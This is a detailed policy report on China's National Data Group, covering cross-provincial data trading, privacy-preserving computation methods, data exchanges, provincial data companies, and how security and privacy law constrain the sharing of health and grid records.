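Suppose a software firm in Zhejiang, on the east coast, is building the fault-diagnosis model described earlier and wants the fault records of a grid company in Guizhou, in the south-west. The firms are invented, but the steps below follow the official design, which no nationwide system has yet fully implemented.

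The firm would start by searching a national catalogue, which under the guidelines would list the data of governments and companies down to county level. The search could miss the records if the firm looks for "line trips" but the grid company lists them as "protection events". For now, the firm would also have to search several marketplaces. At the end of 2025, according to USCC, China had at least 4,000 connected exchanges, infrastructure operators and data merchants, which together offered more than 13,000 products.

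The Guizhou records are in a trusted data space, so the firm has to join it. The NDA's action plan, *可信数据空间发展行动计划（2024—2028年）* (2024), sets the rules for such spaces and aims for more than 100 of them by 2028. The space's operator must verify each member's identity, preferably against police, tax and company records. If the common identity system works, the Guizhou space will accept the firm's registration from Zhejiang. Otherwise the firm will have to repeat the paperwork for every space it joins.

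Next, the two sides agree on terms. The grid company might let the firm use five years of fault records to train one model within twelve months, but forbid it to copy or resell them. The operator turns these terms into rules for software, a technique known as usage control. The software checks each action against the rules and would, for example, block an engineer at the firm from downloading the repair crews' notes.

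Under the action plan, the data provider may also operate the space. A grid company in that position would write the rules, enforce them and keep the evidence, so a customer who disagreed with it would want an outside auditor.

The cheapest way to do the computing is to send the firm an encrypted copy of the data, but the grid company loses control of the file once the firm decrypts it on its own computers. A data sandbox, which works much like Jiangsu's controlled environment, is safer, but it requires the grid company to provide computing power and the firm to bring its model into somebody else's system.

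A sandbox is less useful when several companies hold the records and none will let its share leave its systems. Engineers then have three main ways to compute on the data jointly, each with drawbacks.

In federated learning, the model travels instead of the records. The Zhejiang firm sends copies to grid companies in Guizhou and Fujian. Each company trains its copy on its own faults and sends back only the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. If Guizhou has 6,000 faults and Fujian 2,000, the firm combines the results in proportion and repeats the process:

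- New weights = (6,000 × Guizhou's weights + 2,000 × Fujian's weights) ÷ 8,000

This method can require a lot of network traffic. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 14 gigabytes. Sending it to two companies and back 100 times moves 5.6 terabytes, while the 8,000 fault records might fill only 16 megabytes. Both companies also need suitable chips and consistent labels. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training records from the weights. Adding random noise reduces that risk but usually makes the model less accurate.

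Secure multi-party computation hides the numbers. Suppose three grid companies want to know how many insulators failed in total without revealing their own counts. Each company splits its count into three random-looking shares that add up to it, keeps one, and gives one to each of the other companies.

| Company | True count | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 500 | −300 | −80 |
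| B | 75 | 40 | 200 | −165 |
| C | 205 | −90 | 310 | −15 |
| Total | 400 | 450 | 210 | −260 |

Each company adds up the shares it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums, 450, 210 and −260, add up to the correct total of 400. If B and C told each other their counts, they could subtract both from the total and learn A's. No technique can prevent this, because the calculation requires only the total and their own counts.

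Adding hidden numbers is fast, but multiplying them requires extra messages between the companies. A large neural network performs billions of multiplications for every example, so training one this way can take hundreds or thousands of times as long as ordinary training. The method is better suited to totals, averages and simple scores.

Protected hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a sealed area of a chip. The records arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside that area, where even the computer's administrator should not be able to read them. The grid company can first check a signed record of which program is running there. This method is usually much faster than multi-party computation, so it is the most realistic of the three for training a large model on combined records. However, the parties need chips with this feature and must trust the manufacturer. Researchers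 have repeatedly found flaws that let them extract secrets from such chips.

During the work, the space logs where the data came from, who used it and what changed. The logs must be tamper-proof so they can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The last step is payment. The action plan calls for sharing the proceeds by contribution, which is hard to measure when several holders supply similar data. Suppose Guizhou's or Fujian's records alone would make the model 6 percentage points more accurate, and the two together would add 8. Whichever company joins second seems to contribute only 2 points. A standard solution, the Shapley value, averages each company's contribution over every order of joining, which credits each with 4 points. With 30 suppliers, an exact calculation would need results for more than a billion combinations of datasets, so the parties would in practice estimate the shares or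 agree a price in advance.

### Data that has already crossed a provincial border

A real transaction between Wenzhou, in Zhejiang, and Fuzhou, the capital of neighbouring Fujian, followed some of these steps. According to Beijing News, the Wenzhou side combined local telecom and government data into a reusable product and sent it to Fuzhou over a 数联网, a network that links separate data systems. China Mobile's Fujian branch then merged the product with local data to target services and improve its network. The partners removed identifying details, encrypted the transfer, restricted access and logged the data's movements.

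Fuzhou's data bureau announced the project in May 2026, five months before the group's launch, so provinces can already connect without the group. But China Mobile was both a partner in the project and the user of the data, so the project is a better test of the technology than of demand. A company from another industry with no role in the project would have had more to negotiate.

In other deals, little data has to move. In July 2025, a state company in Chibi, a small city in Hubei, agreed to give a bank in Suzhou access to a service that rates loan applicants. The bank sends a query and receives a rating, while the records behind it stay in Chibi. Beijing News found no published figures on how often the bank has used the service.

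Large amounts of data already move routinely between provinces. The national data survey put the total at 2,949 exabytes (billion gigabytes) in 2025, 19 per cent more than the year before, though much of that is presumably ordinary internet traffic. Agreements and compatible systems are in short supply, and extra cable won't provide them.

### Computing power in the west

AI developers also need chips, which may be cheapest to run in another province. The "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2022, moves computing work from the crowded east to western regions with cheaper land and electricity. It suits work that can tolerate a delay, such as training a model.

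Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia several hundred kilometres from Beijing, has 190,000 petaflops of working capacity, according to Tao and Ma, who cite Xinhua. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) It has taken on 75,000 petaflops of work from Beijing, including model training for ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu. More than 90 per cent of the city's capacity is for AI. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) gives a national total of 2,185,000 petaflops for June, and Ulanqab's AI capacity equals about 8 per cent of that.

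A direct optical cable carries a signal from Ulanqab to Beijing in 2.1 milliseconds. Light travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so the signal covers about 420 kilometres with almost no added delay. For moving training data, however, a link's capacity matters more than its delay. The guidelines call for links of 400 and 800 gigabits a second between the main computing hubs. At 400 gigabits a second, an average high-quality dataset of 13 terabytes would take under five minutes to transfer. All 1,565 petabytes of China's high-quality datasets would take about a year, so developers will have to choose what to move.

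National capacity in June was 177 per cent higher than a year earlier. However, such totals measure the chips' potential output, and many chips have been little used. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) reported that some AI computing centres used less than 30 per cent of their capacity, even though demand was high. Some had outdated or unreliable chips, and others were too small or too scattered. Helen Fang of HSBC had already described idle data centres in The Star's *Tech war* (2024). Government-backed companies had built them, often far from the biggest cities.

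In June 2026 the NDRC, the industry ministry and the NDA reportedly restricted the building of new data centres. According to USCC, local governments and state enterprises may no longer build small data centres, those below 300 million yuan, 1,000 server racks and 2,500 kilowatts. Medium-sized projects need advance approval, and large ones must be built in national hubs. Projects elsewhere lose subsidies and access to the power grid, and developers who misreport a project's size cannot file new ones for three years. These details are second-hand, and Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) still described the guidance as a rumour on 8 July.

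The limits are in tension with a statement the same month by NDRC spokesperson Li Chao, who said market forces would play a decisive role in the computing network, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). If USCC's account is right, officials will decide where most large centres go, and market forces will mainly affect who uses them. The ban on small centres would presumably cover the group too, since it is a state enterprise, which would give it another reason to rent computing power from its shareholders.

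### What the shareholders could add

The phone companies have plenty of capacity to rent out. *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (China Daily, 2026) reports that China Mobile is building AI data centres and gigawatt-scale parks. One gigawatt is 400 times the reported 2,500-kilowatt threshold. The phone companies could also sell "elastic bandwidth", which the guidelines encourage. A developer would pay for a very fast connection for an hour instead of leasing one all year. A 13-terabyte dataset takes 29 hours to transfer over an ordinary one-gigabit line.

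The grid companies could help match computing to the supply of electricity. Yu Yun of China Southern Power Grid told People's Daily that the company wanted to build showcase projects of this kind with the group. A data centre could, for instance, schedule training for windy nights, when power is plentiful, but the savings would have to outweigh the cost of leaving expensive chips idle at other times.

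Other organisations already provide much of what a national network needs. Tao and Ma reported that a national computing platform monitors capacity across the country and lists over 2,000 computing products. In September 2026 Zhejiang's data group and the local branch of China Telecom opened a platform that offers AI models, allocates computing power and handles billing. 第一财经 reported that Xiong'an was running official pilots of city, industry and company data spaces before the National Data Group arrived.

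The group's job is therefore to connect them. Yu Yun mentioned a national operating platform, but by late November 2026 the group had announced no technical design, opening date or fees for it. Its agreements with Hebei and Ningxia cover links between computing centres but do not specify their capacity. Professor Wang Chunhui, an outside expert, predicted in Southern Metropolis Daily that within three to five years the group would lead in connecting the data systems of telecoms, energy and government. The group has published no such timetable.

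### Where the connections could fail

Incompatible systems are the most likely problem, partly because, under the plan, the agencies are encouraging regions and industries to try different designs until the end of 2026. This is a sensible way to find out what works, but each trial leaves behind equipment, trained staff and a supplier contract. If all 31 mainland provincial-level regions kept their own interfaces, engineers would need 465 links to join every pair, whereas a common interface would require only one connection per region.

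The common standards are late for such a tight schedule. The government wants more than 30 basic national data standards by the end of 2026. *数据政策Digital Policy*, a page on the website of Shanghai's economy and information technology commission, lists 22 that had only reached public comment, including one for basic terms. Beijing News reported that Shan Zhiguang and Zhao Wenjing, researchers at the State Information Center, have warned that regional differences in standards, interfaces and security requirements raise the cost of moving data.

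Trusted data spaces could end up as underused as some data centres, because a local government can help meet the target of 100 spaces by building one that nobody needs. The pilot rules, *2025年可信数据空间创新发展试点项目要素条件*, offer some protection by requiring a company's pilot to connect at least 200 firms and have at least 30 per cent of its users active each day. But a pilot could meet both requirements without exchanging any files with another space, so officials also need to count successful requests between spaces.

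Responsibility is also unclear. In the introduction to its translation of the guidelines, CSET notes that the guidelines do not identify which ministries will carry out and enforce the plan. If the identity service in Zhejiang approved an impostor who then stole the fault records from the Guizhou space, each party could blame another, as with errors in public data. The group could offer in its contracts to accept liability, which might persuade cautious data holders to connect. Until somebody accepts it, a grid company has good reason to admit only customers it has checked itself.

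## How it fits with provincial data companies, exchanges and private firms

The National Data Group arrived after many local governments had set up their own data companies. China had 29 provincial data groups by September 2025, according to an industry blue book quoted by People's Daily Online, and cities and counties own many more data companies. China also has dozens of data exchanges, mostly state-run marketplaces where sellers list data products. The National Data Group has to work with these bodies, compete with them or absorb them, and its choice will affect what private firms pay for data and whom they have to ask for it.

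### The provincial companies

Guizhou launched the first provincial data group in 2018, according to *a new SOE*. Shanghai followed in 2022 with a group it billed as the first to make data its core business. Stokols found that by May 2024 every mainland province had a government data body, and most also had a state company to handle the commercial side. The general manager of the data group in Qingdao, a port city in Shandong, compared the work to that of a "primary developer" in China's land market, which prepares sites for others to build on.

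The companies have similar names but very different origins. Beijing formed its group from firms it already controlled, including Capital Information, which builds government computer systems, and a company that issues digital certificates. According to China Daily's *Beijing takes major step in data infrastructure, digital economic development* (2025), the group opened in September 2025 with 3 billion yuan in capital to digitise government offices, run healthcare platforms and manage smart-city systems. Most of this work is IT contracting for the city, and selling data is a small part.

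Shandong's group opened on 19 August 2026, led by Inspur, a large local maker of servers and software. Zhejiang's opened a week later, wholly owned by a steelmaker, Hangzhou Iron and Steel Group. Its general manager, Liang Lipeng, said that it essentially serves the province's AI industry, Beijing News reported. The national group has made a similar promise to AI developers, so Zhejiang may see it as a rival for the same customers. Beijing's company faces less of a threat over datasets, but it could lose work if the national group starts cleaning up records for ministries in the capital.

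Jiangsu went furthest in combining roles. In 2024 it merged assets from several provincial state companies into one group, which became the authorised operator of the province's public data, a trusted third party for industry data, and the builder and operator of the provincial exchange. The group also runs the development centre where outside firms build products. One company therefore prepares the data, supervises its use and runs the market for it. This is convenient for a developer with a simple request, but a developer has few other options if the company treats it badly.

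### Why the exchanges disappointed

China's first data exchange opened in Guiyang in 2015. One of its managers predicted 10 billion yuan in trade, but according to Stokols it was handling about 5 million yuan a year by 2019. Many Guiyang officials later fell in a corruption crackdown, and the head of the city's data bureau was accused of using state data centres to mine cryptocurrency.

Other early exchanges did little better. He and Arcesati (2023) called the pilots "empty shells" that few companies wanted to use. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen tried again from 2021, with firmer government guidance and clearer legal limits. In August 2022 researchers could find only 30 active exchanges, and some had already closed, according to The China Project's *The Chinese government wants a data trading market*.

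The data on offer was part of the trouble. TechNode's *Data for sale* (2021) listed some examples. The Shanxi platform had a collection of adult faces for training AI and another of pictures of the Chinese flag taken on mobile phones, with prices to be negotiated offline. Beijing Financial Holdings Group, a state financial company, supplied the Beijing exchange with 20 kilobytes of companies' licensing and penalty histories, which is a few pages of text. The article also listed a free dataset of Covid testing centres.

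USCC found that datasets on local exchanges were still often duplicates or of poor quality. Open government platforms, which offer data for free, had the same problem, and 85 per cent of their data was incomplete as of 2023. When buyers find little of use, they stop looking, and sellers then have no reason to list valuable data.

Data is also hard to sell to strangers. An investor can buy a share in a company without inspecting it, because every share is the same, but a buyer of fault records needs to see them to judge their worth. Once the buyer has seen them all, it may no longer need to pay. Samples help only if they are typical of the rest. Two companies that already work together can avoid much of this problem, because the buyer knows how the seller collects its data and can complain to a seller it will deal with again.

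Even companies with good data had reasons to avoid the exchanges. A delivery firm's records show where its customers are and what it costs to reach them, and a rival could learn a lot from a supposedly anonymous extract. Large internet companies were also wary after the crackdown on their industry that began in 2020. Exchanges verify their members and keep a log of each transaction, and the Data Security Law requires them to give data to the police and state security bodies on demand, as Hoffman points out. A private contract creates no central record of who bought what, although both companies are still subject to that law.

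There was still demand for data. Research quoted by The China Project estimated the black market at more than 150 billion yuan in 2021. Much of that trade was presumably in personal information that exchanges could not lawfully sell, so they could not have won it by offering better service.

### Bigger volumes, uncertain meaning

Trading has grown a great deal since then. USCC collected these figures for four of the best-known exchanges:

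| Exchange | Opened | Trade in 2023 | Total since opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiyang | 2015 | 2 billion yuan | 5 billion, to August 2024 |
| Shenzhen | 2022 | 5 billion yuan | – |
| Beijing | 2021 | 2 billion yuan | 4.5 billion, to June 2024 |
| Shanghai | 2021 | 1.1 billion yuan | 2.5 billion, to June 2024 |

Guiyang's data trade in 2023 was about 400 times its 2019 level. But government agencies and state companies accounted for most of the data sold there as of 2023, so the growth is a poor measure of private demand.

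Companies made or registered around 20 per cent of all data trades through official exchanges in 2024, up from under 5 per cent in 2021, according to Ran Guo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, whom USCC cites. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the trading volumes USCC reports. It puts the whole market at more than 200 billion yuan a year, and a fifth of that would be more than 40 billion. The latest figures for the 16 exchanges it lists add up to about 37 billion yuan, and most of those figures cover several years.

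The dates do not match exactly, and the market may have been smaller in 2024. Still, much of the 20 per cent most likely consists of contracts that companies negotiated between themselves and then registered. Registration can help prove that a deal took place, but it does not mean that the exchange found the buyer, checked the data or made the price fairer.

The volume figures are also unreliable. Exchanges don't publish detailed totals, so the figures come from research institutes, trade publications and the press, and some contradict one another. USCC warns that its sources often don't make clear whether a figure is annual or cumulative, or whether it includes deals that were merely registered.

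The government has concluded that there are too many data exchanges. In May 2024, 24 of them agreed to align their procedures and naming rules. A policy issued in 2026 calls for strict control of the number of exchanges, with mergers where appropriate, but does not assign that task to the National Data Group.

### Consolidator or partner

Stokols thinks the group is meant to consolidate this patchwork. That seems to conflict with the view of Chen Li of People's Data, who said the group has no authority over the provincial companies. Chen expects local companies to gather and clean local public data and run city systems, while the group does what they cannot easily do alone, such as moving data between regions, operating national data assets and building major infrastructure.

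Stokols describes the group's purpose and Chen describes its legal authority, so their readings conflict less than they seem to. The group could bring order to the market without owning the other companies in it. It has ten times the registered capital of Beijing's data company, and many local companies are short of cash. If the group offered them money, customers and a common technical system, some would probably accept its standards without being required to.

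Chen also said that the group would concentrate on new business and leave existing markets alone. This is more reassuring for provincial companies with steady government contracts than for those that hope to grow. For example, a Guangdong drug company's first purchase of hospital data from Hebei would be new business for the national group, but a Hebei company may have spent three years preparing to make that sale.

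At the launch, no official document had settled how the group and the provincial companies would divide their business, and two days later Beijing News wrote that public information did not yet define the division in detail. No one had announced that the provincial companies would merge into the group or become its branches. Officially, the two levels would share capabilities and experience and develop business together, but this did not specify which of them would bill customers.

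### What a deal between two provinces requires

Most observers agree that data trade across provincial borders is a job for the group. In the Wenzhou–Fuzhou deal, an example of such trade, China Mobile's Fujian branch combined data from Wenzhou with its own. Fuzhou's city data company and a Nanjing information company also took part.

The technical steps were the easier half. Before a similar deal could go ahead today, the parties would have to settle several legal and commercial points:

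- The right to supply. Departments that had shared records with Wenzhou's data bureau would have to agree to their commercial use.
- The permitted uses. The contract would have to say whether China Mobile could also use the data to train a model, pass it to another branch or keep it after the project ended.
- Rights in the combined data. Unless the contract assigns the right to sell the merged dataset, any party could stop the others from registering it.
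- The price. Officials would cap the fee for any data that came through authorised operation, but the companies could negotiate the rest.
- Responsibility for mistakes. Someone has to pay if a wrong record in Wenzhou leads to a bad decision in Fuzhou.

A hospital in Wenzhou and a software firm in Fuzhou that had never dealt with each other would have to settle all this from scratch. The national group could help them most by offering a standard contract, a clear price and a promise to handle disputes. A good lawyer could draft much of this in a month, but it would be harder to get 31 provinces to accept the same text.

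The group would also need repeat customers. A single deal can succeed because officials in two cities want a success to announce. Beijing News similarly wrote that a transaction becomes a repeatable service only if companies can buy repeatedly under clear rules.

### The first two provincial agreements

Hebei, the group's home province, was the first to sign a framework agreement with it. Vice-governor Zhao Dachun and the group's general manager, Chen Ronghui, signed the agreement in Shijiazhuang, the provincial capital, on 18 November 2026. According to 第一财经, it covers developing data resources (including authorised operation of public data), applying AI, building and running data infrastructure, and joint research.

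Ningxia signed two days later at the group's headquarters in Xiong'an. The region is an official hub of the national computing network, and its agreement also covers data security and links between such hubs. The group's chairman, Jian Qin, promised to make Ningxia a priority for the group's work in western China, 新京报 reported.

The public summaries of the two agreements contain few firm commitments. They name no dataset, sum of money or deadline, and Ningxia's rule of starting each item only when it is ready allows either side to wait. Such framework agreements are common between Chinese provinces and central enterprises. They give officials permission to start detailed talks, which can help when a cautious department needs a reason to cooperate.

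The Hebei agreement casts some doubt on Chen Li's division between national and local work. Authorised operation of a province's public data is mostly local work, which Chen assigned to local companies in an interview published the day before the signing. The group may intend only to advise Hebei or to help its data reach other provinces. If it wants to become the operator itself, national rules require Hebei to choose one through fair competition, and other applicants may doubt their chances after a framework agreement signed in front of the acting governor. Ningxia's agreement is closer to the role Chen described, since connecting computing hubs is a job for a national company.

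Both partners were also easy to win over, because Hebei gains from having the headquarters and Ningxia wants more work for its computing centres. An agreement with Zhejiang, Jiangsu or Shanghai, which already have strong data companies, would be much better evidence that provinces find the group useful. The group told state television that it would deepen such cooperation, but no agreement with a third province was widely reported in the next two weeks.

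### Cheaper data or a favoured middleman

People close to the project expect private firms to benefit. Zhang Xianghong, who advises the NDA, told Yicai Global that more market participants would gain access to valuable data "at lower thresholds". Chen Jidong, a law scholar at Tongji University, and Lu Yong of a Shanghai digital commerce association predicted lower barriers to entry in very similar terms, in Shanghai Securities News interviews excerpted by China Daily. According to 李 and 李, the group sees itself as building the market rather than replacing it.

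The argument behind these forecasts is reasonable. A medical AI company with 20 employees cannot negotiate with 40 hospitals in eight provinces, but Alibaba or Tencent could. If the group negotiated once and sold the data to everyone at the same price, small developers would gain the most. They would also benefit from the limits on public data fees and the rule that an operator may not redevelop public data products it has delivered. Guangzhou has separated operation from development since August 2024, with the city's data company running the platform and other firms building on it.

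Some data companies hope to work for the group. Cheng Xiaoli, general manager of a Beijing storage company with a base in Xiong'an's science park, told 李 and 李 that she wanted to help build national data platforms and shared systems for medical data. The group could be an excellent customer for a firm like hers, but it could also become the only major one, able to set the price and later take the work in-house.

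AI developers worry instead that their orders could reveal their plans to the group's telecom shareholders, which sell cloud computing and AI services of their own. An order for 50,000 labelled recordings of customer complaints, for example, would largely reveal what a start-up plans to build. The group would need strict rules to keep such orders from its shareholders, and it has not published any. The ban on redevelopment covers "direct or indirect" participation by the operator, but it is unclear whether that would stop a 15 per cent shareholder from building a rival product. The ban also applies only to public data under the operator's authorisation, so it would not cover data that the group licenses from companies.

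Before the group existed, legal scholars 陈 and 赵 (2021) warned in *数据要素市场高质量发展的竞争法治推进* that separate regional platforms could split the market and that improper government intervention could create administrative monopolies, in which officials use public power to shield a chosen company from competition. They wanted a single national market and stronger reviews of whether government measures harm competition. 侯 and 施 (2026), in *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构*, examined the fear that exchanges, which are companies but also manage trading, would extend their control to deals made elsewhere.

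The group could raise the same fear on a larger scale. As long as companies are free to buy elsewhere, a slow or expensive national supplier will lose business to direct contracts, as the exchanges did. The danger would be far greater if officials made its services compulsory, for example by requiring companies to use its platform to qualify for subsidies or government contracts. The 2026 policy on data services forbids local authorities to impose unreasonable conditions on data trading, but it offers less protection against requirements from the central government.

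### What happened with credit scores

China has already put a state-led intermediary into one part of the data business. In January 2015 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, told eight companies to prepare to offer personal credit scores. They included affiliates of the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent, whose shopping and payment records covered hundreds of millions of people. None of the eight received a licence of its own. Central bank officials objected that the companies were not independent enough, because many wanted to score borrowers with whom they or their affiliates also did business.

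In February 2018 the central bank licensed a new company, Baihang Credit, instead. An industry association that the central bank had helped to set up took 36 per cent, and the eight companies took 8 per cent each. The sensible aim was to let lenders see a borrower's combined debt. If someone owed 20,000 yuan on each of four lending apps, each lender saw only a modest debt, but a shared record would show the full 80,000.

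In September 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba's and Tencent's affiliates were refusing to hand over their loan data to the first licensed credit company, even though they owned shares in it. The second licence, in December 2020, went to Pudao Credit, whose largest shareholder was Beijing Financial Holdings, the state company that had supplied the 20 kilobytes of penalty histories. The central bank then required lending platforms to send borrowers' personal information for credit decisions through a licensed credit company instead of straight to banks. The rule took effect in January 2022, with a grace period until the middle of 2023.

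Like Baihang in 2018, the National Data Group has official backing and large shareholders but no power to make anyone hand over data. If private companies hold back again, the government will again have to choose between offering them better terms and making them use the intermediary. After the government's earlier choice, private platforms still collected the data and banks still paid for it, but state-led companies gained a place in transactions that had previously gone ahead without them.

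There are good reasons why officials might not repeat it. Credit scoring is a licensed business with an obvious public risk, and a few companies held most of the useful new data. But industrial data is spread among thousands of factories, hospitals and utilities, and a single compulsory channel for all of it would be slow and very unpopular, including with state companies. Private firms would also have less influence over the National Data Group, in which private investors hold no shares, than they had over Baihang, where the eight companies together held 64 per cent.

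## What security and privacy law allow

Three national laws limit what the group may do with the records it obtains. They bind state companies as well as private ones.

- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, sets security duties for anyone who runs a computer network.
- The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers recorded information of every kind and grades it by the harm that a leak or misuse could cause.
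- The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers information about identifiable people.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They provide for state support in building data resources to train AI and raise the fines for poor security, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). A company can now be fined up to 2 million yuan for failures that cause a large-scale leak, twenty times the old maximum. For operators of critical infrastructure, the new maximum is 10 million yuan.

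Lower-ranking rules contain most of the practical detail. The State Council's regulation on network data took effect in January 2025. Measures on assessing data risks followed on 20 August 2026, according to Allen & Gledhill's *China introduces new requirements for network data security risk assessments* (2026).

### General, important and core data

The classes in the table come from the Data Security Law, which Stanford University's DigiChina project translated as *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The last column is partly judgement, because the law does not list what each class of data may be used to train.

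| Class | What belongs in it | What the holder must do | Supply to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Everything outside the other two classes | Take ordinary security measures; regulators encourage a risk assessment every three years | Allowed, if the holder obtained the data lawfully and follows the privacy rules |
| Important | Data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health | Name a responsible manager, assess the risks every year and report to regulators | Possible after a further risk assessment, sometimes only with a regulator's consent |
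| Core | Data bearing on national security, the "lifelines" of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests | Follow a stricter regime | Unlikely in an ordinary commercial dataset |

Regulators and local governments publish guidelines for their own industry or region, and organisations then identify their important data and submit catalogues of it, as the Jamestown Foundation's *China's "Important Data" Regime Challenges Global Norms* explains. The group may have to compare dozens of local guidelines, whereas a company working in one city has only one set to follow. If the group merges records from several provinces, it will probably have to follow the strictest guidelines among them.

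A dataset's class can also change as it grows. Under the 2025 regulation, data may count as important because of its precision and scale. The financial sector has gone furthest in setting numerical thresholds. In June 2026 six agencies issued a guide that sets the quantities at which personal financial information may become important data, according to 段志超 and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Han Kun. If the group buys several datasets of general data and combines them, the result could therefore count as important data.

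A developer needs the detailed version of the grid fault records discussed earlier, with the exact position of every weak line. That file would also be useful to a saboteur, so a regulator would have good reason to classify it as important data. A count of faults by province and cause is harmless, but it lacks the detail the developer needs.

### One request for hospital records

Suppose the group wants to supply an AI company with the records of two million stroke patients from 20 hospitals to train a model that predicts second strokes. The rules for this hypothetical case are in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

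Health records and records of a person's movements are "sensitive" personal information. An organisation may handle them only if it has a specific purpose, needs them for that purpose and protects them strictly. If it relies on consent, it must get separate consent, meaning that the person agrees to this particular use instead of signing a general form. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian must agree.

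The patients gave their details to receive treatment. Training a commercial model is a new purpose, so the hospitals must ask for consent again. They must also name the recipient and obtain separate consent to the transfer. The same applies when the group passes the records to the AI company. One form could probably cover both transfers if it named both companies, but adding a second AI company would require asking the two million patients again.

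The law allows some uses without consent, for example to fulfil a contract with the person, carry out a legal duty or respond to a public health emergency. A hospital can therefore report an infectious disease without the patient's consent. Selling training data fits none of these exceptions well. A law or a State Council regulation could add another, but the national rules for authorised operation rank below both. A city's decision to appoint the group as its operator would therefore probably not replace the patients' consent. A draft standard of June 2026 includes examples of when companies can do without consent, but it is not binding (Li and Zhou, 2026, *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection*).

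A hospital can more easily hire the group to clean its records, because the rule on consent to transfers does not cover contractors. But the group would have to follow the hospital's instructions and return or delete the records when the contract ended, so it could not supply them to the AI company.

Asking for consent would also damage the dataset. Patients who had died or could no longer communicate would be missing, so the model would learn too little about the worst strokes. The AI company would still have plenty of records, 600,000 if 30 per cent of the patients agreed. Patients can also withdraw consent later. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, so the company could probably keep the trained model, but it would have to leave those patients' records out of the next version.

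### Why removing names is not enough

The hospitals could avoid most of this by anonymising the records, because anonymised data is outside the privacy law. To count as anonymised, it must be impossible to identify a particular person from the data or to restore the original. If the hospitals replace names with codes and keep the key, they have only "de-identified" the records, which still count as personal information because someone with additional information could identify the patients.

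A phone company's location records are exactly this kind of additional information. Suppose a hospital file without names shows that a woman from a certain district stayed overnight on 3 March and again on 17 April. The phone company's file, also without names, shows which phones were in the building:

- 1,000 phones were there overnight on 3 March.
- One in 50 of them was there again on 17 April, which leaves 20.
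- One in 20 of those normally spends the night in the woman's district, which leaves one.

Long records of movement are so distinctive that a few dates and places are often enough to match a person's phone data to their hospital file. The phone's usual night-time position then reveals the person's home, and the file reveals their diagnosis. Giving only the month of each hospital stay would leave many more possible matches, but a model that predicts when a second stroke will happen needs the exact dates.

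European regulators made this dependence on other data explicit in draft guidelines of July 2026. The same dataset can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines do not apply in China, but by the same reasoning the group could find it harder to treat its data as anonymous. A start-up with only the hospital file might be unable to identify anyone, while the group might manage it if its telecom shareholders supplied location records.

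China's technical rules on anonymisation are still developing. Beijing published a draft local standard in 2025. A controlled environment like Jiangsu's also helps protect anonymity, because an analyst inside it cannot freely bring in a second file and match the records to identify people.

### Who answers for a leak

If the stroke records leak, whoever was handling them must act at once and notify the regulators. It must also tell the patients, unless it has effectively prevented any harm. Liability then depends on the arrangement:

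- If the hospitals hired the group as a contractor, they decided what the data was for and had to supervise the work, so patients would turn to them first. The group has its own duty to keep the records safe.
- If the hospitals and the group decided on the purpose together, they are jointly liable, and a patient can claim from either.
- If the hospitals transferred the records outright, the group answers for its own handling of them.

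The patient does not have to prove carelessness, because a company that causes harm must pay unless it can show that it was not at fault. But when a hospital, the group and an AI company all hold copies, it may be hard to establish whose copy leaked.

Grave violations of the privacy law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual revenue. Fifty million yuan is one six-hundredth of the group's registered capital. Managers may have more to fear, since regulators can fine them up to 1 million yuan each and ban them from senior posts for a time. Government bodies do not face the company fines; their superiors order them to correct the problem and discipline the officials responsible.

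Some regulators also leave responsibility for data with the office that produced it. The transport ministry's data security measures of June 2026 follow the principle that whoever runs a service also manages its data and data security. The principle is sensible, but it gives the office another reason to refuse the group's requests.

Leaks and misuse of personal data are a problem in China. In August 2026 police published ten cases in which criminal networks obtained personal data through inducements, hacking and help from insiders, according to People's Daily Online's *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026). The following month the CAC, the internet regulator, published a case against a Chongqing property company that had stored more than 5,000 items of customers' facial data and used them for marketing without separate consent. The company received a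 warning and a fine, according to HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026). It is much easier to fine a local property company than a central enterprise such as the National Data Group, whose plaque a vice premier unveiled.

### Pooling adds value and risk together

Combining scattered records makes them more valuable and, for the same reason, riskier. A hospital file linked to location records could help researchers study how far stroke patients travel for treatment, but it would also let a blackmailer find those patients.

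Pooling records can increase the exposure to leaks even when the pooled system is more secure. Suppose each of the 20 hospitals holds 100,000 records and has a 2 per cent chance each year of leaking them all. On average, 40,000 records leak a year. The group then copies all the records to a system with a 0.5 per cent annual chance of leaking them. Because the hospitals keep their originals, the copy adds an average of 10,000 leaked records a year, an increase of a quarter. The largest possible single leak also grows from 100,000 records to two million. Federated learning, which sends the model to the hospitals, would avoid the extra copy.

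Regulators plan to supervise the largest collections of personal data more closely. The CAC's draft rules of August 2026 would require companies to apply for designation as large handlers if they handle information on at least ten million people and meet criteria concerning their services and national importance. These companies would also need an oversight committee, according to China Briefing's *China Large-Scale PI Processors* (2026). The phone companies easily exceed the ten-million threshold, and the group would too if it took in identifiable records from even one large province.

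### A responsible company and a powerful state

Officials and their supporters answer that a central enterprise is the safest body to hold such data. 黄 and 马 argued that giving the work to one would help establish who is responsible, if the limits of its authority are clear and supervision is sound. Regulators can watch one company with named managers and a resident discipline team more easily than hundreds of small contractors. The group's managers include Hu Xiao, formerly of the CAC.

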